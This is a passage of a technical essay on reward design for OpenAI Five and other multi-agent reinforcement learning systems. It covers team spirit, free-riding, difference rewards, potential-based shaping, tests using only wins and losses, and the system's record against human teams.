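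Song and colleagues considered blending in the average reward of the other robots. This is equivalent to team spirit, though their average leaves out the robot itself, so in a team of five their coefficient equals 0.8τ. They rejected it because the average depends on what the others do, which can keep learning from settling. Instead, they include in each robot's reward the best result its neighbours could still achieve after its move, whatever the neighbours actually do. If moving up and moving right are equally good for a robot but only moving right leaves its neighbour a clear path, moving right earns more. The calculation has to try out the neighbours' possible moves, of which there are five for a robot on a grid and at least 8,000 for a Dota hero.

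### The schedules and the evidence for them

OpenAI compromised by starting with a low τ and raising it as the agents improved. In the 2018 version of the reward, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97, and in the training run that produced the system that beat the champions, it rose from 0.3 to 1. OpenAI planned the same range for the Rerun but stopped training at 0.8 because the agents had already overtaken OpenAI Five. The team also briefly drew τ at random for each game, hoping for more varied play, but gave this up when it didn't seem to help.

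The experiment behind these schedules covers only the beginning of training. Berner and colleagues trained several teams with different fixed values of τ, using batches of data an eighth the size of the Rerun's, and measured how soon each team reached a given TrueSkill rating. Up to a rating of about 125, a little above the hand-coded bot, the team with τ = 0 learned fastest. The teams with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the team with 0.5 was first to reach 150 and 175. The researchers were able to run each setting only once, and four identical runs of their standard set-up had differed by about 2 points, so small gaps between neighbouring values mean little. Overall, the best τ rose as the team got better, as expected from the argument about noise.

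Berner and colleagues hypothesise that the best value of τ eventually rises to 1, because τ = 1 rewards what they actually want. The Rerun offers some evidence that raising τ all the way to 1 is unnecessary. Its τ stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, by which time its rating was 210, then rose to 0.8 over a day or two and never went higher. The Rerun still became far stronger than OpenAI Five, whose τ had reached 1. At 0.8, the sacrifice in the example above still lowers the hero's reward by 0.04, so the agents evidently did not need a direct reward for every useful sacrifice. They also received the full reward for towers and victories at any τ, which gave them another reason to help each other. However, the Rerun differed from the original run in many other ways, above all in having the final code from the start, and nobody knows whether it would have become even stronger with τ at 1.

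Team spirit has a mixed record outside Dota. In *Megaverse*, Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) built a fast simulator with eight tasks, such as searching a maze or collecting objects, and trained teams of two and four agents on them. They raised τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. On seven of the eight tasks, this made no difference or made the agents worse. For example, agents can score well in the maze and collecting tasks while ignoring one another, so sharing the reward only made it harder to tell whose actions had earned it.

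The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower. The reward for placing a box doubles with each level, so whoever places the top box earns far more than those who placed the boxes below. Without team spirit, the agents competed for rewards, and teams of four did worse than a single agent. With it, teams of both sizes improved. Dota resembles the tower more than the maze, since teammates compete for last hits. Petrenko and colleagues used the same team spirit schedule for every task, and raising it more slowly or capping it lower might have done less harm on the other tasks.

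### The Divine Rapier

Because τ rises gradually, the agents encounter different parts of the game at different levels of sharing. OpenAI saw a possible consequence of this during the Rerun. The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that, unlike others, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and players on either team can then pick it up. As the Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill rating both dropped. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, the agents kept improving.

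The original run had shown no such problem. Berner and colleagues think this is because they added the Rapier to that run only in November 2018, after τ had reached 1, whereas the Rerun's agents had it from the beginning, when τ was low. They suggest that an item that can change hands makes rewards more variable, so the network can't learn to make the reliable reward predictions that training depends on.

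The formula supports part of this, since a high τ would remove swings in reward, but only those within the team. If a hero dies and a teammate picks up its Rapier, the rewards that the item helps to earn move from one hero to the other. At τ = 0.3 this changes each hero's reward considerably, but at τ = 1 only the team's total matters, so the swap cancels out. If an enemy picks up the Rapier, the whole team loses reward at any τ.

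Another explanation, which OpenAI's experiment can't rule out, is that the original agents were good enough not to die with the Rapier. By November 2018 they had been training for five months and were much better players than the Rerun's agents were when they first got the item. Removing the Rapier showed that the item caused the drop, but only a run that introduced it to unskilled agents at τ = 1, or to skilled agents at τ = 0.3, could show whether team spirit was responsible.

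### Free-riding

Lazy agents free-ride, collecting the team's reward without contributing to it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field's problems, describes how this can happen without any incentive to be idle. When one of two agents learns something useful first, the other tends to get in the way whenever it tries something new, and the shared reward falls. The slower agent learns to keep still, although with practice it could have become as useful as its partner. Pina, De Silva and Artaud found in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) that a team can solve its task while some members do nothing, so the team's results may not reveal the problem. They estimated whether each agent's observations had any causal connection with the team's reward, and penalised agents whose observations had none. This made the idle agents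 more capable and improved the team's results.

Free-riding can also be an agent's best choice if the team shares the reward for an effort but only the agent making it is penalised. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses a game in which two players receive the same reward, minus a penalty for their own effort. The game has three stable outcomes: both players work, or either one works while the other free-rides. The paper proposes making the players averse to the risk that their partner will change its behaviour. This risk is greatest for a free-rider, because it depends entirely on its partner. Above a certain level of risk aversion, only the outcome in which both players work remains stable.

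OpenAI's reward could produce this kind of free-riding at low values of τ, because every hero receives the team rewards in full, but a hero that gives up individual rewards to help the team bears most of that loss itself. Suppose four heroes are attacking a first-tier tower early in the game and have a 60% chance of destroying it. A fifth could raise the chance to 80%, or stay in its lane and collect 200 gold. Joining the attack adds 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 to each hero's expected reward, or 2.25 for the team, while the gold is worth 1.2, so joining is better for the team. At τ = 0, though, the fifth hero would gain only 0.45 by joining and give up 1.2, so it stays in its lane. With sharing, the gold is worth only 1.2 × (1 − 0.8τ) to that hero, and joining becomes the better choice once τ passes 0.78.

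At τ = 1 this conflict disappears, because all five heroes receive exactly the same reward and share the same losses. The learning problem remains and is at its worst, since an idle hero receives as much reward as a busy one. Raising τ gradually is sensible because the agents learn basic skills while their reward still clearly reflects their own contribution, then lose the incentive to free-ride once they have something to contribute. OpenAI Five's shared network was another safeguard. All five heroes learned from one another's experience and the line-up changed from game to game, so no single copy could fall permanently behind, although the network could still have learned to play a particular hero passively.

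### Difference rewards

Team spirit divides up the rewards that the heroes have earned and never asks what would have happened without one of them. An older approach starts from that comparison. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA developed it for large groups of learning programs, such as the routers in a computer network. An agent's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

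where G is the score of the whole team. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

For the two examples above, let G be the sum of the five raw rewards. If one hero earns 1 and the rest earn nothing, G is 1 with that hero and 0 without it, so its difference reward is 1. Removing any other hero leaves G unchanged, so each of the others gets 0. In the sacrifice example, G is −1 + 2 = 1. Without the first hero there is no sacrifice and G is 0, so that hero's difference reward is 1. Without the teammate, the first hero still gives up 1 but nobody benefits, so G is −1 and the teammate's difference reward is 2.

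| Situation | Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hero earns 1 | That hero | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | Each of the others | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One hero gives up 1, a teammate gains 2 | The hero that gives up 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | The teammate that gains 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| | Each of the others | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In both cases the credit is as clear as at τ = 0 and the incentive is as cooperative as at τ = 1, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does. Any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount, and the subtraction removes much of the variation that comes from everyone else. Unlike team spirit, difference rewards don't divide up a fixed total. In the second example they add up to 3, although the team scored only 1.

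Wolpert and Tumer compare a shared reward to stock options. Options give every employee a reason to help the company, but they work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see their own effect on the share price. They tested the idea on 60 simulated agents who choose which nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x × e^(−x/c) to the group's enjoyment, where c sets how many people the bar can comfortably hold. With c = 3, the third visitor of the night raises the total by about 0.08 and the tenth lowers it by about 0.09, and these changes are the visitors' difference rewards. In all six versions of the problem, agents that received the group's total as their reward did poorly. The most successful reward was the difference between the actual result and the result if the agent had taken an average action, rather than stayed at home.

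The bar is an easy case for the designer. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, list what the calculation requires: a formula for the team's score, a record of what happened, and a list of everything in the record that the agent affected. The designer doesn't need to run the simulation again. A bar-goer affects only the attendance on its own nights, so a single number is enough to capture its effects, whereas a hero in Dota affects nearly everything in the game within a few minutes.

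*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls the comparison "fictional" because it blanks out the agent's part of the record without working out what would have happened without it. If one of four attackers is removed from the record of a tower's fall, the formula can't determine whether the other three would have destroyed it. The designer would have to guess or replay the scene without that hero. Replaying even one step for each hero means five extra simulations per decision, and the Rerun already used 51,200 processors for the ordinary games. A fight for a tower lasts much longer than one step, and the designer would also need a way to save a match and restart it from the middle.

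Difference rewards work well where replay is possible. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of eight simulated firefighters, changing only the reward. The simulator calculated each agent's difference reward by replaying each step without that agent's firefighting. Teams were scored on how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. Over eight training runs for each reward, teams scored 26.6% with a shared reward, 24.7% with local rewards for treating ground at or near the fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards. The teams with difference rewards beat both of the others in every matched pair of runs. The replay has to use the same random events as the original step. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the replay, the variance of the difference reward became 934 times as large.

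The shared reward here corresponds to τ = 1, and the local reward resembles a solo reward. Moghaddasi did not test a blend of the two, so the experiment doesn't show whether difference rewards would beat a well-chosen team spirit schedule. It does show that the replays are hard to avoid. A common substitute is a neural network that learns to predict how the team would have done if an agent had acted differently. Teams trained with this substitute scored 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. The networks predicted the team's overall results very well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

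Teams of language models face the same choice, but they have the advantage that their situation consists of text, which a program can save and restore exactly. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), difference rewards are an attractive answer to free-riding in such teams, but generating the alternative conversations takes too much computation. The paper instead proposes less demanding comparisons that mostly reuse text the models have already produced. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* adds that some questions can't be answered without such a comparison. For example, if a coordinating model brings in a helper and the task succeeds, the record doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without the helper.

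Even an exact replay with one agent removed can give a misleading measure of that agent's contribution. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used several agents to describe one region each of a medical image, and another agent to combine their descriptions into a report. The paper measured an agent's contribution by deleting its description and generating the report again. But the combining agent had never worked with a description missing, so the result also depended on how well it coped with the gap. Similarly, if a designer removed one hero from a Dota team trained only as five, the team's score would fall partly because that hero had been useful and partly because the other four had never learned to play without it.

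## Checking whether the shaped reward still serves winning

OpenAI trained its agents to maximise a reward set by the event weights and team spirit, but the designers wanted the agents to win. If an agent can collect more reward by winning less, training will push it to win less. A designer can prove that this won't happen if the shaping takes a particular mathematical form. Otherwise the designer has to train agents and test them, for example by comparing them with agents that learn from wins and losses alone.

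### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows how a sensible bonus can go wrong. A bicycle starts on the first of four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move between positions towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it rolls forward and back. Riding straight to the goal earns 106, but without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by rolling back and forth for long enough.

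Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every move back. Rolling forward and back then gives a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. In effect, the four positions now have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move adds the change in score to the bicycle's reward.

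Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state of the game, s, a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Over a whole game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

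[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero when the game ends, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy, and the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it.

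Potential-based shaping gives an agent early feedback but adds nothing to its total discounted reward over the whole game. An agent that raises its score, or potential, by 10 points receives the reward for this at once. While the score stays there, the formula subtracts (1 − γ) × 10 at every decision, which is about 3.3 points a minute at OpenAI's usual early horizon of 180 seconds. When the game ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses the 10 points.

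Individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem only ensures that no policy can raise its total reward by looping. For games that never end, the paper also assumes that the potential has upper and lower limits, since an agent could otherwise keep collecting shaping reward forever without losing it later.

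It is easy to overlook the last step, which is to subtract the agents' remaining score when the game ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both state that in games of finite length the potential, meaning the score given to a state, must be zero in every final state. The bicycle's goal can keep its score of 9 because every completed ride ends there and gets the same 9 points. A game of Dota can end in a win or a loss, with the teams rich or poor, so letting the agents keep their score would favour some endings over others.

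Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the game. A reward outside the potential form can still lead to excellent play, but without a guarantee.

A potential affects how fast an agent learns, and Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Some learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. For several of these algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting the estimates from the potential instead of from zero. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, which saves time if it is accurate but takes time to unlearn if it is not. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the reward that the best policy could still expect from each state, but a designer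 who already knew that would have little need to train an agent.

### Several learners at once

When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to this case. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping again changes an agent's total reward by −Φ(s₀), whatever that agent does. Shaping therefore doesn't affect which changes of policy would benefit the agent, so the set of equilibria stays the same. This holds even if each agent has a different potential, or if only some of them receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations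 for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse as well, that any other form of shaping may change the equilibria of some game.

A game can have many equilibria, though, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns 9, and a risky one, where each agent picks one of two actions. They earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The equilibria are taking the safe branch, matching on one action, and matching on the other. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to take the safe branch.

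The researchers trained agents for 100,000 games and repeated each experiment 100 times:

- Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time.
- With a potential that gave matching a high score, they always learned to match.
- With a potential that gave mismatching a high score, they never learned to match and settled for the safe branch instead. They did so after about 10,000 games, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle.
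- With plain bonuses that they never had to repay, they learned to mismatch.

In the last case the agents earned bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. After the loss of 10 for mismatching, that outcome brought in a total of 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe branch, so the bonuses had created a new equilibrium. The misleading potential could not create one, but it did steer the agents away from the best equilibrium, probably because their early attempts on the risky branch ended badly so often that they gave up on it.

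Which equilibrium the agents reach matters more for a team than for a player in a one-on-one game. Lu and colleagues note that every equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game has the same expected payoff, so it makes little difference which one training finds. Five heroes who choose their actions separately can end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. OpenAI's agents may have been close to such an equilibrium when all five crowded into one lane. The heroes shared a network, which makes it easier for them to change together, but training still changes their behaviour in small steps. Even a reward that satisfied the theorem exactly could have left them crowded into one lane.

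### Where OpenAI Five's reward leaves the form

Berner and colleagues describe their reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but add that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". They don't list the reasons, though a reader can work them out from the reward rules.

The way OpenAI shared the reward is not among them. Suppose that every hero's shaping did come from a potential. Blending it with the team's average at a fixed team spirit, and then subtracting the enemy team's average, would produce the same blend of the heroes' potentials, which is itself a potential. The departures are in the event rewards and in the time factor:

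| Part of the reward | What the potential form requires | What OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
| Health and mana | γ × new score − old score | New score − old score |
| Gold, experience, last hits and kills | Interest during the game and repayment at the end | The agent keeps the reward |
| Towers, barracks and damage to the ancient | The same | The agent keeps the reward |
| Dying | A refund, at the latest when the game ends | No refund |
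| Time factor | Multiply the score | Multiply each change in the score |
| Lane penalty | A charge for leaving the lane and a refund for returning | A charge for every second outside |

Leaving out γ makes the least difference. The change in a score can be written as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The rest, which OpenAI in effect did not deduct, is a small ongoing reward for being in a state with a high score. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a hero at full health, which has a health score of 2, earns 0.67 a minute for staying healthy, as much as it would get for 111 gold at the start of a game. This distortion shrank over the original training run, which ended with a horizon of 840 seconds, where the same reward is worth only 24 gold a minute.

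Letting the agents keep their score at the end of the game is more serious. If a team earns more gold than its opponents at a steady rate throughout a 45-minute game, each extra unit of gold per hero adds about 0.0023 to that hero's reward after the time factor is applied. The difference in reward between winning and losing is about 11, because the winners gain 5 for the win and 0.5 for the ancient, while the losers lose the same amounts. A team that led by 4,700 gold per hero and then lost would therefore collect about as much reward, before discounting, as a team that won without a lead.

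In a real game, a team that far ahead usually wins, which is why the reward worked despite the missing guarantee. Gold and towers lead to victory often enough that agents who pursue them also learn to win. The risk arises when pursuing them no longer helps a team win. Suppose a team has its opponents trapped in their base after 30 minutes and can finish the game at any time. At a horizon of 840 seconds, waiting another minute reduces each hero's discounted reward for the win and the ancient by about 0.47. If the heroes each gain about 380 gold more than their opponents during that minute, the reward for the gold makes up for the loss. Proper potential-based shaping would remove this incentive to wait, because the agents would have to give back the reward for the gold.

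Berner and colleagues report no such stalling, and OpenAI Five finished its second game against OG in less than 21 minutes. One likely reason is that waiting gives the opponents a chance to recover. The time factor also limits what a team can gain by waiting. Even if a hero had a steady income forever, the total reward from it would be no more than the reward for 19.6 minutes of that income at full weight.

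The time factor breaks the potential form in a different way. Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that a potential can change over time without losing its guarantee, so OpenAI could have multiplied the score itself by the factor. It multiplied the changes in the score instead, so a loss and a later recovery no longer cancel. A hero that loses health and regains it a minute later gets back only 95% of the reward it lost. Heroes start with full health, so a loss always comes before the recovery. The agent therefore loses a little reward each time this happens and can't exploit the cycle.

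The lane penalty could not come from a potential function, because a hero that leaves its lane and returns to where it started has still been penalised for every second outside. The designers wanted this penalty to change what the agents did, at least in training. The network received its lane assignment as an input, so it could learn to stay in the assigned lane during training and still roam freely in real matches.

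A potential might have dealt with the crowding too. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested shaping in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. Some of its schemes encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates or to take on particular roles. In Dota, a similar potential could have rewarded heroes for spreading out and taken that reward away when they bunched up again, without changing which sets of policies are equilibria. But the actual penalty exposed the agents to many different arrangements of heroes, and a single potential would have favoured one.

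It is unclear how much OpenAI would have gained from using the exact form throughout. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning, but that the results depended much less on the size the designer chose for each reward. That would have helped OpenAI, which set its weights once and hardly tuned them. The drawback is that agents would have had to learn to predict a large adjustment at the end of each game, offsetting the earlier shaping rewards.

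### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI had no proof that the shaped reward still served winning, so it rated its agents by match results rather than by shaped reward. During training, a separate group of computers kept downloading the latest version of the agent and matching it against opponents of known strength, mostly at a similar level. After 750 games they recorded a new TrueSkill rating, which took about two hours. If the agents had begun to collect more reward while winning less, their rating would have fallen.

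This check can miss weaknesses that a new version shares with its opponents. Most of the 83 reference opponents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, which had learned from much the same reward. If that reward had led all of them to neglect some part of the game, none of them would have exploited the same neglect in a new version. Matches against people were a better test for such weaknesses, but far fewer were played.

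A more direct check is to remove the shaping and compare the results, as OpenAI did in its two win-only experiments. In the one-against-one experiment, the bot reached a rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 with shaped reward. OpenAI ran that experiment on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, a small fraction of what OpenAI Five was using by then. Since neither player has teammates, the experiment tested only whether the bot could work out which moments had mattered to the result.

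The five-against-five experiment was a harder test. A reward for winning is the same for all five heroes, so team spirit has no effect and the reward is fully shared from the first game. The agents still reached a rating of 155 and learned to coordinate fights, although no hero received a reward for its own part in one. So event rewards and individual credit are not strictly necessary for teamwork, at least up to this level.

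The two experiments mainly measure how much faster agents learn with shaping. They give little evidence about whether the shaped reward is the right goal for an already strong agent. A rating of 155 is 99 points below the version that beat OG, and beginners have so much to learn that almost any sensible reward will improve them. If maximising gold and towers ever conflicts with winning, this should show up at high skill levels, where the easy improvements have run out.

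Results from small runs are also hard to extrapolate, because these runs update the network from smaller batches of play. Larger batches average out more noise, and a reward that comes once per game is very noisy. A win-only run might therefore catch up somewhat at full scale, or it might get stuck, as the one-against-one bot did for a while, and never recover. The win-only team and its comparison team also had different horizons, which adds to the uncertainty. Berner and colleagues call the trade-offs of sparse rewards an interesting direction for future work.

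A better test would start with a strong agent, remove the event rewards and continue training to see whether it wins more. OpenAI ran a similar experiment on the horizon. It resumed training an agent that had used a 180-second horizon, this time with various longer ones. The agent won more games, with smaller gains at the longest settings, between 6 and 12 minutes.

The horizon also affects how much a future win counts. A 5-point win 15 minutes away has a present value of 0.03 at a horizon of 180 seconds, 0.41 at 360 seconds and 1.7 at 840 seconds. Lengthening the horizon therefore moved the agents' goal closer to winning, and they played better. But it also gave more weight to towers and gold several minutes away, so the improvement could have come from better planning in general. Rerun beat OpenAI Five in nearly every game with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, so even a very strong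 team evidently did not need a heavy direct weight on the final result.

### The zeroed team spirit embedding

OpenAI found the clearest sign of a gap between the shaped reward and winning by accident. Early in the project, it briefly drew team spirit at random for each game from four fixed values. The network received each value as its own embedding, a list of 128 numbers learned during training. When OpenAI stopped the random draws, it couldn't easily remove this part of the network, so it kept one of the four embeddings as an input that was the same in every game.

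Much later, a team member investigating a failed change to the network replaced the 128 numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but Berner and colleagues report that its shaped reward was approximately the same. They believe this is why training had never found the improvement. Training adjusts the network to increase the shaped reward, and this change hardly increased it.

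A real improvement in win rate can easily be hidden by small differences in the rewards for gold, experience and health. In the reward table, each hero gains 5 points for a win and loses 5 for a defeat, which average out to zero if the two teams are equally strong. A team that wins 55% of the time gains an average of 0.5 points per hero per game from this part of the reward, about as much as a hero earns for 83 gold picked up at the start. A hero that collects 10,000 gold over a 45-minute game earns more than 20 points for it. Discounting makes the improvement in winning even harder to detect for most of the game.

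The result has two possible explanations. The zeros may have made the agents give up some other reward in exchange for more wins, in which case the shaped reward was slightly misaligned with winning. Or the total reward may have risen by about half a point, too little to notice, in which case the shaped reward did favour winning, but too weakly to be useful. "Approximately the same" is too imprecise to tell which explanation is right.

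The effect is modest. A 55% win rate corresponds to a little more than 1 TrueSkill point, while OpenAI's otherwise identical small runs differed by about 2 points. The finding is still odd, because a random change to a trained network almost always makes it worse. The researchers tried shifting the same 128 numbers in other random directions, and the agent got worse every time. They don't know why zero is special. The rest of the network could also have done anything these numbers did, since a constant input only shifts the next layer by a constant amount. The reward barely reflected at least one improvement in winning, but one case isn't enough to tell how many more there were.

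### AlphaStar

DeepMind's full-scale system AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game with long matches and hidden information, like Dota. It reached professional level at about the same time as OpenAI Five. Its reward was based on winning or losing, with no set values for units, buildings or resources. AlphaStar is therefore much stronger evidence than OpenAI's small runs that a win-or-loss reward can produce expert play.

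Berner and colleagues explain that AlphaStar's training used statistics from recorded human games, such as the order in which players put up their buildings. An agent could therefore practise sensible openings without having to discover them from the final result. These statistics gave AlphaStar human knowledge of the game, as event weights and scripts did for OpenAI Five, so training without event rewards still required expertise.

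The two systems also differed in other ways that affect learning from a sparse reward. AlphaStar trained in a league of agents, some of which specialised in beating particular others, while OpenAI Five used plain self-play. During training, the part of AlphaStar that predicted future reward also took the opponent's hidden information as input. Berner and colleagues note that this improved AlphaStar's training and consider it a promising idea for Dota. Better predictions make it easier to tell whether a decision helped, which is most valuable when the only reward comes at the end of the game.

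StarCraft also avoids half of the credit problem, because in the matches AlphaStar played, one player commands a whole army and the credit for a win does not have to be divided among teammates. It therefore remains open whether five separate agents could reach OpenAI Five's level by learning from wins and losses with the help of human games. By 2017, OpenAI had collected expert games that it could have used to try this.

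## Testing against new opponents, heroes and game versions

OpenAI Five trained only by playing against current and older versions of itself. Matches against people tested whether what it had learned also worked against opponents who had learned the game in other ways. These matches were tests of policy transfer, because the agents did not learn from them.

### Matches against professionals

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI let five volunteers from an audience play first, and the agents beat them within 14 minutes. They then won two games against a team of commentators and lost a third, for which the audience had picked the heroes. Berner and colleagues list this and all later matches against strong teams:

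| Date | Opponent | Result | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a Chinese all-star team | 0–2 | – | 52, 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG e-sports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | – |
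| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 | – |

The two losses in late August came at The International, a few days after OpenAI moved the agents to a new version of the game and to the normal rule of one courier per team. OpenAI concluded that the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripts, and did not blame the courier change. Its engineers had also made hurried changes to the learning rate in the last days before the event, which Berner and colleagues later listed among the project's bloopers.

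In August, the agents' wins all took 25 minutes or less, and their losses all took more than 35. This fits their early preference for group fights, which the shaped reward may have encouraged. The Wire's *DotA Redux* also noted that the heroes seemed reluctant to split up at The International, although a team usually has to split up to keep an advantage on such a large map.

By October the agents could also win long games, and from then on they won all 12 of their recorded games against professional teams. The reward had changed little, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times more training, after which the final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. However, team spirit and the horizon also increased during the run, and both affect how much agents value a distant win.

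WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG picked an unusual line-up for the first game because it thought OpenAI Five was weak against early ambushes and unpredictable play. About five minutes in, OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes, and the estimate rose to 95%.

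OpenAI Five had an advantage before that game began. The two teams take turns picking heroes, and OpenAI had used the network to estimate the chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible match-ups among its 17 heroes. A program then picked the hero for which OG's best reply would lower OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning the least. After OG's first pick, that estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. These figures come from an agent that had only played itself, so they may be wrong for heroes that people play differently, such as Riki, one of OG's later picks.

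### The public Arena

Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the system to the public in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the team. Irpan (2019) expected somebody to find an exploit that worked.

Between 18 and 21 April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 games (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some as soon as both sides had picked their heroes. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

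Since most of the players were far weaker than OG, the system's losses are more informative than its win rate. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games. The 115 people who beat the system had an average rating of 6,500 on Dota's matchmaking scale, and 63% were in the top rank. Teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games.

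One team won ten games in a row. The other 28 winning teams won 32 games between them, so at least 24 of them won only once. OpenAI had frozen the network for the event, so a team could repeat a successful strategy without the agents adapting to it.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* gives the only detailed description of the ten-win team's method. The team avoided group fights and spread out to attack buildings in different lanes, a tactic called split-pushing. They protected their own buildings by killing the agents' creeps before they reached the base, since buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the agents' ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly with items that do extra damage to buildings, and the agents were too slow to defend it.

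Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-coded bots. The results mostly support him, because players shared the system's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord and still won only 42 games. But a skilled team with the right plan could evidently beat the system repeatedly, and the event lasted only three days.

### What caused the defeats

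The shaped reward could explain part of this, because it favours group fights in the short run, and the ten-win team exploited the lanes that the agents left empty. The first game against OG included a small sign that the agents preferred fighting. A few of OG's heroes came to save a tower, and most of the agents' heroes left it to chase them. That could have been good play, though, and the tower still fell soon afterwards.

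The agents likely failed to defend the ancient because they had seldom practised against this kind of attack. Both teams in a training game used OpenAI Five's network, so if its heroes preferred to stay together, their opponents did too. The reward does not explain the failure, because it gave the agents a strong incentive to defend. Under the final reward rules, each hero loses about 6.1 points if its ancient falls after 30 minutes, far more than it loses for any other single event at that stage.

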